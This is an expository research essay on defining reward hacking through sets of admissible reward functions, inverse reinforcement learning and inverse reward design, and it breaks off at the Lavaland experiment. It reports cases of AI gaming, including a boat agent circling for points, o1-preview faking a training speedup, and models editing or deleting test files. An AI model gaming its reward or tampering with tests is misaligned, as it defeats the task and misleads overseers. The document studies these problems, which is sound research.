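# Representing designer intent as a set of reward functions rather than one true reward

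## The assumed true reward and the doubt about it

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. A designer writes a rule that scores the system's behaviour, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to raise its score. Sometimes the system scores highly by doing something the designer did not want, which researchers call reward hacking, specification gaming or just gaming. Most researchers explain this by comparing the designer's rule with a "true reward", a second rule that they assume states what the designer really wanted. Usually nobody has written this second rule down, so some researchers instead use a set of rules, each an acceptable reading of the designer's intent, and examine how the behaviour scores under all of them.

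OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes a well-known case of reward gaming in the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most players take the goal to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go with a good race. Their agent ended up in an isolated lagoon, where it circled and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

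Nothing went wrong as measured by the game's points. To call the circling boat's behavior gaming, we need another measure on which it does badly, and the obvious candidate is the informal goal of finishing the race. The researchers and the game's players had that goal in mind, but it isn't part of the scoring. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the story and adds that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or there had been no lagoon. The points would still have matched the goal just as badly, but perhaps nobody would have noticed.

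### Return as reward times visits

A few terms make the comparison exact. A reward function $R$ gives a number $R(s,a)$ to each situation $s$ and action $a$, stating how good it is to take that action there. A policy $\pi$ says how likely the system is to take each action in each situation. The return of a policy, $J(\pi,R)$, is the total reward it can expect to collect. Later rewards usually count for less: with each step their weight shrinks by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. The reward function that the designer actually gives the system is the written reward. (Most of the literature says "proxy reward", a name that already assumes there is something for it to stand in for.)

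One more quantity does a lot of work later. The occupancy measure of a policy is how often it visits each pair of situation and action, with the same discount on later visits. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, scale it so that the frequencies add up to one:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,P_t(s,a).$$

Here $P_t(s,a)$ is the probability that a system following the policy is in situation $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. With the return on the same scale, it is each reward multiplied by how often the policy earns it, and added up:

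$$J(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example of a household robot that earns 1 for cleaning the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen. A robot that cleans the attic and the kitchen earns 4. If every room is worth 1 instead, the same work earns 2, and we can calculate this without running the robot again. The formula separates what the system does (the visit frequencies) from how good that is (the rewards), so anyone who knows the frequencies can score a fixed behaviour under any number of reward functions.

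### What the usual definitions assume

Early definitions of reward hacking appealed directly to the designer's intent. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described it as a clever, easy solution that formally maximises the designer's objective but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Their example was an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no messes and so closes its eyes. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They cited an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead.

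Designers are sometimes delighted by a solution they never thought of, such as Move 37, which astonished human experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped block and Move 37 on one spectrum and conceded that they had no objective way to tell such solutions apart. Move 37 was easy to approve of because everyone agreed that the goal was to win, but many tasks have no such agreed goal.

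Later work represented the designer's intent as a reward function, the true reward, and took that function as given. Skalse and colleagues offered the first formal definition of reward hacking, which happens when optimising the written reward leads to poor performance by the true reward. They call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Nearly every pair is hackable when all policies are considered. Laidlaw and colleagues compare the system with a base policy, such as a standard model of human driving in a traffic simulator. Under their definition, hacking occurs when the written reward correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, but optimising the written reward leaves the system with less true reward than the base policy earns. Without the correlation requirement, rewarding the exact opposite of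 the goal would also count as hacking, which seems wrong.

Three papers from 2026 still assume a true reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* posits a true, unobserved objective that captures what developers actually want. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy represent the designer's preferences over outcomes with one reward function and treat the written reward as an approximation to it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* trains policies against a set of plausible rewards, but it defines that set by correlation with the true reward.

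Stipulating the true reward is sometimes harmless. *Countdown-Code* (2026) introduces a small coding task in which a program can check exactly whether the model's solution is right. The paper counts a run as hacking when the tests pass but the solution is wrong, that is, when the written reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. Because the experimenters invented the task, they can define what solving it means. The paper contrasts this task with the most advanced settings for AI agents, where the true reward is "judgment-laden" and takes a lot of resources to measure. The accusation of gaming matters most in those settings.

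The phrase "reward hacking" also has more than one sense. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an online essay, separates exploiting a badly specified reward during training from cheating on a task that a user has stated in words. Its example of cheating is OpenAI's o1-preview, which was asked to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of a model). The model made the script copy the reference model and add random noise to imitate the effect of training. Either kind of reward hacking can occur without the other. Training may reinforce a pet word more than developers intended, which isn't cheating on a task, and a model may learn to cheat from reading documents about cheating, with no faulty reward involved. Here, "gaming" has the training sense of doing well by the written reward while doing poorly by what the designer intended. But cheating on a stated task also involves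 a gap between a score and an intention, so the same doubt affects both. The essay itself refers to a true reward only "to the extent" that one can be well defined.

### Whether there is a single function to find

In the boat race example, OpenAI described the goal as finishing quickly and preferably ahead of the others. One boat might win a slow race by ramming its rivals, while another sets a fast time and comes third. A reward function has to specify how many seconds a place is worth. Probably nobody at OpenAI had an answer when they added the game to their benchmark, because they had no reason to think about it. If so, many reward functions fit the informal goal equally well, and nothing the researchers had said or thought identifies one of them as the true reward.

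That case involves one team and a simple game. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming tasks, has harder cases. In one, a model faces an ambiguous problem and edits the test file so that it accepts every correct output. This could be tampering or a repair the designer would have welcomed. In another, a model deletes the test files after the tests have run, which doesn't change the results, but most people would still object to it. In both cases the designer may never have considered the behaviour, and *EvilGenie* acknowledges significant ambiguity about which label to apply.

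Designers can also have conflicting aims and no settled way of trading them off. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) describes someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona. This person may prefer Lisbon, may find the two cities incommensurable and pick one arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and talked themselves into a preference. The choice looks the same in all three cases, and no amount of such data can reveal a preference that does not exist. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons. If so, a designer who answers a question about an unforeseen case may be forming a preference on the spot.

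The designer may also be several people. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, stresses that intentions and values vary across individuals and groups and often conflict, even over a single decision. Großmann also objects that "intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed, which makes it easy to reconstruct afterwards. Unless someone fixes the relevant intention before seeing the outcome, almost any harmful result can later pass for "unintended". As a remedy, Großmann draws on negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time.

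One defense of the single true reward comes from *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), which assumes that a designer could, given enough time, write their preferences down as a program. The designer is then uncertain about the true reward only because they haven't done that work yet, and a probability distribution can represent the uncertainty. This assumption is convenient for proving theorems and may well be true for some designers and tasks. It is less convincing about seconds and places. A designer who thought about that for a week would probably arrive at a number, but the assumption takes for granted that the number existed all along rather than being formed during the week.

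"Nobody knows what the designer wanted" can describe two different situations. Under *unknown intent*, the designer has one definite reward function in mind, or would recognise it, but observers do not know which it is. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes unknown intent and treats the written reward as an observation about what the designer actually wants. Under *indeterminate intent*, no single function is the one the designer meant, so observers have nothing to discover. Großmann draws a related distinction between deciding what the target should be and finding out what people want, and notes that the target can change over time, partly because AI systems change what people want.

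A set of reward functions means different things depending on whether the designer's intent is unknown or indeterminate. If intent is unknown, at most one member of the set is right, and the others are there because the evidence has not yet ruled them out. More evidence should shrink the set, and the weight on a member can be the probability that it is the right one. If intent is indeterminate, several members remain acceptable however much anyone learns. A weight then cannot be the probability of being right, so it has to come from something else, such as the share of a design team that favours a given reading. Observers often cannot tell which situation they are in, because different situations can leave identical records, as they do for the three people who chose Lisbon.

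### A set in place of the single function

Early versions of the idea were about training. Amodei and colleagues suggested making an agent uncertain about its reward function, so that it would avoid large effects on its surroundings. They also suggested combining several rewards that stand for the same informal objective, by taking the average or the minimum, and they warned that some bad behaviours might fool all the rewards at once. The same move can serve to judge a behaviour after training. Let $R_w$ be the written reward, $\pi$ the suspect policy, $\pi_0$ a baseline policy to compare it with, and $\mathcal{R}$ the admissible set, meaning the reward functions that each count as an acceptable reading of the designer's intent. Then $\pi$ is gaming if

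$$J(\pi,R_w) > J(\pi_0,R_w)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi,R) < J(\pi_0,R)\ \text{ for every } R\in\mathcal{R}.$$

The unanimity rule requires that the policy beat the baseline on the written reward and do worse than the baseline under every admissible reward. A majority rule requires only that the rewards under which the policy does worse carry more than half of the total weight. If $\mathcal{R}$ has a single member, the comparison is again with one true reward, much as in Laidlaw and colleagues. In the boat example, researchers could disagree about how many seconds a place in the race is worth and still agree that circling in a lagoon is worse than racing, so they can judge the policy without settling that number.

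The formula leaves three choices open, and the importance of one of them, the baseline, is easy to underrate. If the baseline is a competent human player, the circling boat does worse under any reward given only for finishing. If the baseline is a boat that never leaves the start line, both boats get zero, so the circling boat is no worse than the baseline and by the formula is not gaming. Marklund and colleagues criticise the base policy in *Correlated Proxies* on similar grounds. The base policy is a free choice, so a policy can do worse than a very good one without doing harm, and a single reference point cannot separate a slight shortfall from a disaster. They use two reference values instead. Harm begins below the value the designer would get with no agent deployed, and its severity is scaled using the value of a course of events unrelated to the designer's preferences, which is typically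 far lower.

If all the reward functions in the set must agree that a behavior is wrong, a single eccentric one can prevent that judgment. For example, if the set includes a reward function that treats the race as a spectacle and assigns value to fires and collisions, the circling boat's behavior may not count as wrong. A majority rule is harder to block in this way, but it needs weights, and when intent is indeterminate, it is unclear who should supply them.

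The designer can write down the set of rewards before training starts, which would meet Großmann's demand for a target that nobody can adjust in hindsight. But someone must still decide to exclude the spectacle reward and include rewards with different prices for a place. Großmann has a similar worry about proposals to align AI with principles that a fair process produces, because they move the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. The set-based definition is open to the same objection. Its defenders need to show that people can agree on which readings of an intent are acceptable even when they can't agree on which one is true.

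## Finding every reward that fits what the designer does and chooses

One way to fill the admissible set is to gather evidence about the designer and keep every reward function that fits it. This evidence can come from designers doing the task themselves or choosing between alternatives. The reward they write is also evidence, but it raises separate problems. Researchers have studied behaviour and choices as evidence for about 25 years, mostly aiming to find a single reward function.

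Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for reward functions that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and characterised all the reward functions that make an observed policy optimal. There are usually a great many, including a constant reward, which gives the same number to everything the system could do. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward, because every policy is optimal under it.

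Even unlimited data of the same kind leave several reward functions possible, a problem called partial identifiability. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) demonstrates this with a simulation that assumes full knowledge of the optimal policy and of how the environment responds to actions. The fitting procedure found a reward that reproduced the policy closely but differed from the one used to generate it.

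Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, describe the usual responses when several rewards fit the same behaviour. Some researchers pick one reward by a rule of thumb, and others add information or assumptions until only one is left. More recent work keeps the whole set and postpones the choice. Keeping the whole set is the natural option for judging whether a behaviour is gaming, because picking one reward from it would mean arbitrarily treating that reward as the true one.

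### A boat with two places to be

Suppose the boat from CoastRunners can be in only two places, on the course or in the lagoon. At each step it either stays where it is or crosses to the other. A reward function is four numbers: $a$ for staying on the course, $b$ for leaving it, $c$ for staying in the lagoon and $d$ for returning to the course. Each step's reward counts half as much as the one before ($\gamma = 1/2$). The boat starts on the course, and the designer takes the controls and keeps it there.

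Racing in this way earns $a + a/2 + a/4 + \dots = 2a$. A boat that crosses to the lagoon and circles there forever earns $b + c$. A boat that shuttles back and forth earns $(4b+2d)/3$. The designer's racing is optimal exactly when neither alternative beats it:

$$2a \ge b + c \quad\text{and}\quad 3a \ge 2b + d.$$

Infinitely many reward functions satisfy both conditions. Here are four of them, with the return each one gives to the three policies.

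| Reward function | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | Racing | Circling | Shuttling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Generous lagoon | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Return bonus | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The generous-lagoon reward gives more for a step of circling than for a step of racing. It still fits the designer's behaviour, because getting to the lagoon takes a step and later steps count for less. Suppose somebody accuses the circling boat of gaming and takes the shuttling boat as the baseline. The circling boat does better than the baseline under the generous-lagoon reward and worse under the return bonus. The demonstration can't settle whether the circling boat is gaming, because the designer never went near the lagoon. This problem is likely to be common, because people often complain about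 behaviour the designer would never have shown.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general way to work out how much ambiguity about the reward function remains after seeing a body of evidence. The paper treats a source of evidence as a function $f$, where $f(R)$ is the evidence that a designer with reward function $R$ would produce given unlimited data. Two reward functions belong to the same group if $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, and these groups make up the invariance partition of $f$. Unlimited data from that source identifies the right group but cannot narrow the choice any further.

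Whether that is a problem depends on what the reward is for. Let $g(R)$ be the thing somebody wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2),$$

that is, if all the rewards left in the group lead to the same result. Skalse and colleagues call this ambiguity tolerance. The sheer size of a group is a poor guide to it. As Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, a reward and a large multiple of it can be far apart numerically and still rank all policies alike, while a very small reward and its negative are close together and rank them in opposite orders.

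Two changes to a reward function are harmless for nearly every purpose. One is positive scaling, $R' = cR$ with $c > 0$, which amounts to a change of units. The other is potential shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives a number to each situation, and set

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the situation that follows. Added up over a whole run with discounting, the extra terms cancel in pairs until only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting situation. Every policy that starts there gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays as it was.

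In the boat example, take the course-only reward and let $\Phi$ be 0 on the course and 2 in the lagoon. The new reward is $a=1$, $b=1$, $c=-1$, $d=-2$. It gives a point for leaving the course and takes two away for coming back. Anyone who inferred a strange intention from these numbers would be misled, because racing still earns 2, and circling and shuttling still earn 0.

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by some combination of shaping, scaling and moving reward between an action's possible results without changing the action's average reward. Two reward functions can share their optimal policies under much weaker conditions. For example, the generous lagoon and the return bonus both make racing optimal from the start, but they rank other policies differently. Evidence that is good enough for training a new boat may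 therefore be too weak to support an accusation about an old one, because training requires only the best policy, whereas an accusation compares two policies that may both be far from the best.

Skalse and colleagues work out what remains open under each of the main kinds of evidence, assuming an unlimited supply:

| Evidence from the designer | What can still vary |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal |
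| Slightly random behaviour, with known randomness | Potential shaping |
| Error-free rankings of whole runs | Shaping and scaling, possibly more |
| Choices between gambles over whole runs | Shaping and scaling |
| Comparisons of short fragments, with known randomness | Nothing |

(The table leaves out some small print. Rewards for impossible events always stay open, behaviour also leaves open the averaging change just described, and for whole runs the shaping function must have the same value at every starting point.)

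It may seem odd that a designer who makes mistakes reveals more than one who makes none. The reason is that the standard models of error make costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones, so the frequency of a mistake shows how much it costs. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the resulting set in closed form, for a designer who collects reward while also keeping their choices as random as possible. Leaving out its time index, the formula is

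$$R(s,a) = \log \pi(a\mid s) + \nu(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')],$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the observed probability of each action and $\nu$ can be any function of the situation. The terms in $\nu$ are potential shaping with the sign reversed, so only shaping remains open.

That precision comes from the assumed model of error as much as from the data. To learn how a noisy racer values circling, an observer would have to wait until the racer entered the lagoon by mistake and circled a few times. Comparisons avoid the wait because someone can show the designer two runs, but they also depend on a model of error. If a designer picks each run half the time, then under the standard model, the runs are equally good. A designer who finds the runs incomparable and chooses arbitrarily, like the person choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, could produce the same even split.

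Even a complete, error-free ranking of runs may not determine how the designer ranks policies when the environment involves chance. Each policy is then a gamble over runs. If we know only that the designer prefers run A to B and B to C, we can't infer whether they would prefer B to a coin toss between A and C.

All of this assumes that the environment stays the same. Skalse and colleagues also consider a reward learned in one environment and used in another, such as a simulator and then real water. If the reward can depend on where an action leads, and actions lead to different places in the second environment, a reward that fits the first perfectly can take almost any value in the second. An observer who judges a deployed system by demonstrations from a simulator should therefore expect a much larger set of possible rewards than if the system were used only in the simulator.

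### Feasible sets and degrees of fit

Researchers call the set of rewards that fit a demonstration the feasible set. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, define it for an expert, which here means the designer, whose policy is $\pi_E$. Write $J^*(R)$ for the highest return that any policy can get under $R$. If the expert is optimal, the feasible set is

$$\{R : J^*(R) - J(\pi_E,R) = 0\}.$$

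If the expert is fallible, with a shortfall somewhere between $L$ and $U$, it is

$$\{R : L \le J^*(R) - J(\pi_E,R) \le U\}.$$

When $L = 0$, allowing for mistakes can only enlarge the set. A positive $L$ excludes the constant reward, because no behavior is suboptimal under that reward.

Older definitions required the expert's action to be best in every situation, including situations the expert never reaches. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, drop that requirement because a fixed dataset cannot show what the expert would do in those situations. In the boat example, the choice of definition decides whether the set includes the generous lagoon reward, under which a boat already in the lagoon should stay there. If the designer would in fact have steered back to the course, the older definition excludes this reward, but nobody watching the race could know that. When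 the data are incomplete, Lazzati and colleagues propose estimating an inner set of rewards that surely fit and an outer set of rewards that might. The outer set is the more cautious choice for an accusation of gaming, since under the unanimity rule each added reward could clear the suspect.

An observer can also shrink the set by restricting the form of the reward. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a small grid of white and shaded cells in which the reward depends only on a cell's colour. The feasible rewards are then those that give white cells a weight $w_0$ of zero or less and shaded cells a weight of at most $2.539\,w_0$, so shaded cells must be at least about two and a half times as bad as white ones. This result relies on the designer caring only about colour. The 2024 work on large state spaces shows that if the permitted form is too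 narrow to explain the behaviour, the only reward left may be the one that is zero everywhere.

A strict test of whether a reward belongs to the feasible set is also fragile. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues prove this with a one-step task that has $S$ possible starting situations and two actions. In every situation, the first action earns $\theta$ and the second earns zero. An expert who always takes the first action is optimal for any $\theta$ between 0 and 1. If the expert takes the second action in just one situation, the feasible set shrinks to $\theta = 0$. An observer must therefore check every situation before trusting the set, which is impractical when there are millions of them. Yet if all starting situations are equally likely, that one deviation lowers the expert's expected reward by only $\theta/S$.

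They measure how well each reward fits the expert's behavior by its shortfall, $J^*(R) - J(\pi_E,R)$, instead of only testing whether it belongs to the feasible set. In their example, an expert who could eat a muffin, a cake or a soup eats the muffin. One reward gives 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup. Another gives 1 to the cake and 0 to the other two. The feasible set excludes both because neither makes the muffin optimal, but their shortfalls are 0.01 and 1. An observer can then set a threshold and keep every reward whose shortfall is below it. Estimating shortfalls takes far less data than determining membership, and in suitably structured environments the amount no longer depends on the number of situations. However, this approach leaves some uncertainty about rewards close to the threshold.

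The threshold is a choice, and whether a reward meets it depends on the reward's scale. If we multiply the second reward by 0.01, the cake is worth 0.01 and the muffin and soup are worth nothing. The shortfall is now 0.01, the same as for the reward that rates the muffin almost as highly as the cake, even though the ranking of the foods and the muffin's value relative to the cake haven't changed. A threshold therefore means little until somebody fixes a common scale for the rewards. A good fit also doesn't narrow down the rest of the ranking. If the cake and the soup swap places in the first reward, the shortfall remains 0.01, because eating a muffin carries no information about either.

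### Several imperfect demonstrators

Designers often work in teams, and every member of a team may be bad at part of the task. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, published in May, combine evidence from several such people. Each demonstrator $k$ comes with a declared limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far they fall short of the best policy. The method builds a feasible set for each person and keeps only the rewards that belong to all of them:

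$$\{R : J^*(R) - J(\pi_k,R) \le \epsilon_k \ \text{ for every } k\}.$$

The rewards must be non-negative and add up to one so that the limits are comparable. The theory also assumes that the declared limits do not exclude any of the rewards to be recovered.

Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge this set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator spends enough time doing things no earlier demonstrator has done and declares a small enough limit on its shortfall. They also prove, more surprisingly, that no demonstrator needs to be nearly optimal. It is enough that, for each reward that would make the best policy look bad, at least one demonstrator's evidence rules it out. This works only when the declared limits are close to the demonstrators' real shortfalls.

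They tested the method on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 hidden portals, where each demonstrator knew about only one portal. The best route under the reward that the method selected fell short of optimal by 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with twenty. With a standard method that fits one reward to the pooled behaviour, the shortfall only fell from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method treated the demonstrators' ignorance of the portals as a lack of interest in them. In a second experiment, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and a small language model learned from them to score answers. The model scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one 64 percent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 percent with all five. The standard method averaged 32 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

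These results are good for training but less helpful for judging gaming. Both experiments evaluate only the reward in the set that best separates the demonstrators from a known poor policy. They show that the set contains a good reward and that a simple rule can find it. The theorems cover the whole set, but the set they recover is the one a single perfect demonstrator would have produced. In the boat example, that set still contains both the generous lagoon and the return bonus.

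The assumption about the declared limits is also hard to check. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice and suggest tuning them. A constant reward satisfies every limit, so the set of rewards is never empty, even when the limits are too strict or the demonstrators want different things. Checking whether any reward remains therefore can't reveal either problem.

### When the model of the designer is wrong

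Every method so far relies on a behavioural model, an assumption about how the designer's behaviour follows from their reward. Skalse and Abate study what happens when this assumption is false. Suppose the observer assumes $f$, but the designer, whose reward is $R^*$, behaves according to $g$. The observer sees $g(R^*)$ and keeps every reward $R$ with $f(R) = g(R^*)$. This set contains $R^*$ only if $f(R^*) = g(R^*)$. If the model mispredicts what the designer would do, the method excludes their actual reward, and more data will only make the observer more confident in the wrong set.

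Excluding $R^*$ is harmless if the remaining rewards are equivalent to it for the purpose at hand. Skalse and Abate find that the standard models tolerate some errors of this sort but are very sensitive to others. Even a mild mistake about the discount factor, or about how the environment responds to actions, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

The two-place boat shows how this can happen. Suppose the designer's actual reward is the generous lagoon. With $\gamma = 1/2$, racing earns 2 and circling 1.5, so the designer races. An observer who assumes a more patient designer, with $\gamma = 0.9$, calculates that racing earns 10 and circling 13.5. The observer concludes that a designer with this reward would circle, and wrongly removes it from the set. Course only still fits, so the observer gets no warning of the mistake. Overestimating the designer's patience tends to remove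 the rewards that value circling most.

Real designers probably differ from the standard models in these respects. Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence that, contrary to what most methods assume, people do not discount the future at a constant rate and are often sensitive to risk. An observer could try to learn the behavioural model from the same behaviour as the reward, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that this always admits degenerate solutions. Widening the set offers some protection, but to keep the generous lagoon under the wrong discount factor, the observer would have to accept a shortfall of 3.5 out of 13.5, which would also let in many rewards that nobody intended.

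### Checking the set against the disputed behaviour

An observer rarely needs to know everything about the set. The useful question is which of its members still disagree about the behaviour in dispute, and answering it can be fairly easy. For known visit frequencies, return is just a weighted sum of rewards, and Kim and colleagues describe their feasible set by linear constraints. So an ordinary linear program can search the set for the largest and smallest values of

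$$J(\pi,R) - J(\pi_0,R),$$

where $\pi$ is the suspect policy and $\pi_0$ the baseline. If both values are negative, every member of the set agrees that the suspect does worse. If one is positive and the other negative, the search also produces two specific rewards that disagree, which somebody can show to the designer.

Two things can spoil the check. The first is a constant reward, which always gives a difference of zero, so the observer can never condemn a suspect under the unanimity rule while that reward remains in the set. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (2024) looks for the single reward that puts the expert furthest ahead of a policy that acts at random. An observer can adapt this by requiring every reward in the set to put the expert ahead of the random policy by some minimum margin. This removes constant rewards, but somebody has to choose the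 margin. The second is using the designer's own demonstration as the baseline. If the observer has assumed that the designer is optimal, no reward in the feasible set can rank the suspect above the designer, so agreement that the suspect does no better follows from that assumption and gives no further information about the suspect.

With the shuttling boat as the baseline, the difference for the circling boat is $c - (b+2d)/3$. This is 1.5 under the generous lagoon and $-1$ under the return bonus, so the set doesn't determine which boat is better. If the designer had said, before anyone saw the trained boat, that going back to the course again and again is better than staying in the lagoon, the reward would have to satisfy $b + 2d > 3c$. This rules out the generous lagoon, as well as the course-only and constant rewards, which score the two boats equally. Another hundred laps of perfect racing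 would not have ruled out any of these. Under every remaining reward, circling scores lower than shuttling.

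## Treating the written reward as evidence of what was meant

A designer who writes a reward function usually has some setting in mind and picks numbers that would make the system behave well there. The written reward is therefore evidence of the designer's intent, but only weak evidence about settings the designer never considered. Inverse reward design, a method from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, uses the written reward and the setting the designer had in mind to assign a probability to each reward function the designer might have meant.

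"Inverse Reward Design" uses the running example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to drive to a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She designs the reward function with only lawns and dirt paths in mind. After deployment the robot meets lava, to which her reward function gives an arbitrary value, and a robot that only maximises the written reward may drive into it. But a reward function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same driving on Alice's lava-free maps. Her choice is therefore no evidence against that reward function, and the robot should allow that it may be what she intended.

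### From one written reward to a distribution

Describe a run of the robot, $\xi$, by its features $\phi(\xi)$, such as how many cells of dirt, grass and lava it crosses. A reward function is then a list of weights $\theta$, one for each feature, and a run earns $\theta^\top\phi(\xi)$, which is each weight times its count, added up. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the weights the designer wrote, $\theta^*$ the weights that state what the designer wants, and $\tilde M$ the environment the designer had in mind. Finally, let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of the robot's runs in $\tilde M$ when it follows the written reward. The observation model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in $\tilde M$, as measured by $\theta^*$:

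$$P(\tilde\theta\mid\theta^*,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(\beta\,\theta^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big).$$

The number $\beta$ measures the designer's skill. At zero the designer writes rewards at random, and at high values they almost always write one that produces the best available behaviour.

Bayes' rule turns the model round. Start with a prior $P(\theta)$, the probability of each candidate before anyone sees the written reward. The posterior, its probability afterwards, is

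$$P(\theta^*=\theta\mid\tilde\theta,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(\beta\,\theta^\top\tilde\phi)}{Z(\theta)}\,P(\theta),\qquad Z(\theta)=\int\exp(\beta\,\theta^\top\phi_{\theta'})\,d\theta',$$

where $\phi_{\theta'}$ stands for the average features the robot would collect in $\tilde M$ if the designer had written $\theta'$ instead.

The normalising constant $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities of all the rewards a designer might have written add up to one. Because of it, a candidate gains only if it gives the behaviour produced by Alice's reward a high score compared with the behaviour other written rewards would have produced. Otherwise, the formula would favour candidates that give high rewards to everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken this to how people understand "some of the apples are red". Listeners infer that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have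 said so.

$Z(\theta)$ is very hard to compute. Each value of $\theta'$ in the integral requires solving a planning problem to find how the robot would behave under that reward, and there may be infinitely many values. One approximation uses a finite sample of them. Another replaces the integral over written rewards with an integral over possible runs, which turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out what it would do in $\tilde M$ under the written reward, then reasons as if it had watched Alice demonstrate that behaviour $\beta$ times. Under this second approximation, a written reward gives the robot no more information than the demonstration it would generate, and leaves it uncertain about much the same things.

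No run in Alice's environment crosses lava, so the lava count is zero in $\tilde\phi$ and in every $\phi_{\theta'}$, and the lava weight drops out of both the numerator and $Z(\theta)$. If the weights are independent under the prior, the posterior for the lava weight equals its prior. A weight of $-1000$ is then as probable as it was under the prior, even though a set containing only rewards numerically close to the written one would exclude it.

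### Which environment the designer had in mind

The two-place boat example shows how much depends on $\tilde M$. Suppose there are only two reward functions, one for finishing the race and one for points, and either could be the written reward or the true one. The first gives 1 for finishing and 0 for collecting points, and the second does the reverse. The written reward is the one for points, $\beta$ is 2, and before we take the written reward into account, the two functions are equally likely to be the true one.

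If $\tilde M$ includes the lagoon, the points reward leads to circling and the finishing reward leads to racing. A designer who wanted the boat to finish would write the points reward with probability $e^0/(e^0+e^2)$, about 0.12, while one who wanted points would write it with probability 0.88. The posterior probability of the points reward is therefore 0.88, and the circling boat is probably doing what the designer wanted. If $\tilde M$ is a course with no lagoon, both written rewards lead to racing, because the targets lie along the route. The written reward then carries no information about which candidate is right, and the probability of each stays at 0.5.

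The second calculation is closer to what happened, since the researchers had assumed that points would go with a good race. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this by defining $\tilde M$ as the environment in which the designer believes the system will run. But the game the boat trained in contained the lagoon, and an observer who took $\tilde M$ to be that game would have concluded that the boat was not gaming its reward. To use the method in a dispute about gaming, somebody has to establish what environment the designer had in mind. Records of that are usually poor, and a designer accused of carelessness has a reason to remember picturing a course without the lagoon.

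### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid on which a robot moves in four directions. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test map was 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava, both for a robot using their method and for one that took the written reward literally.

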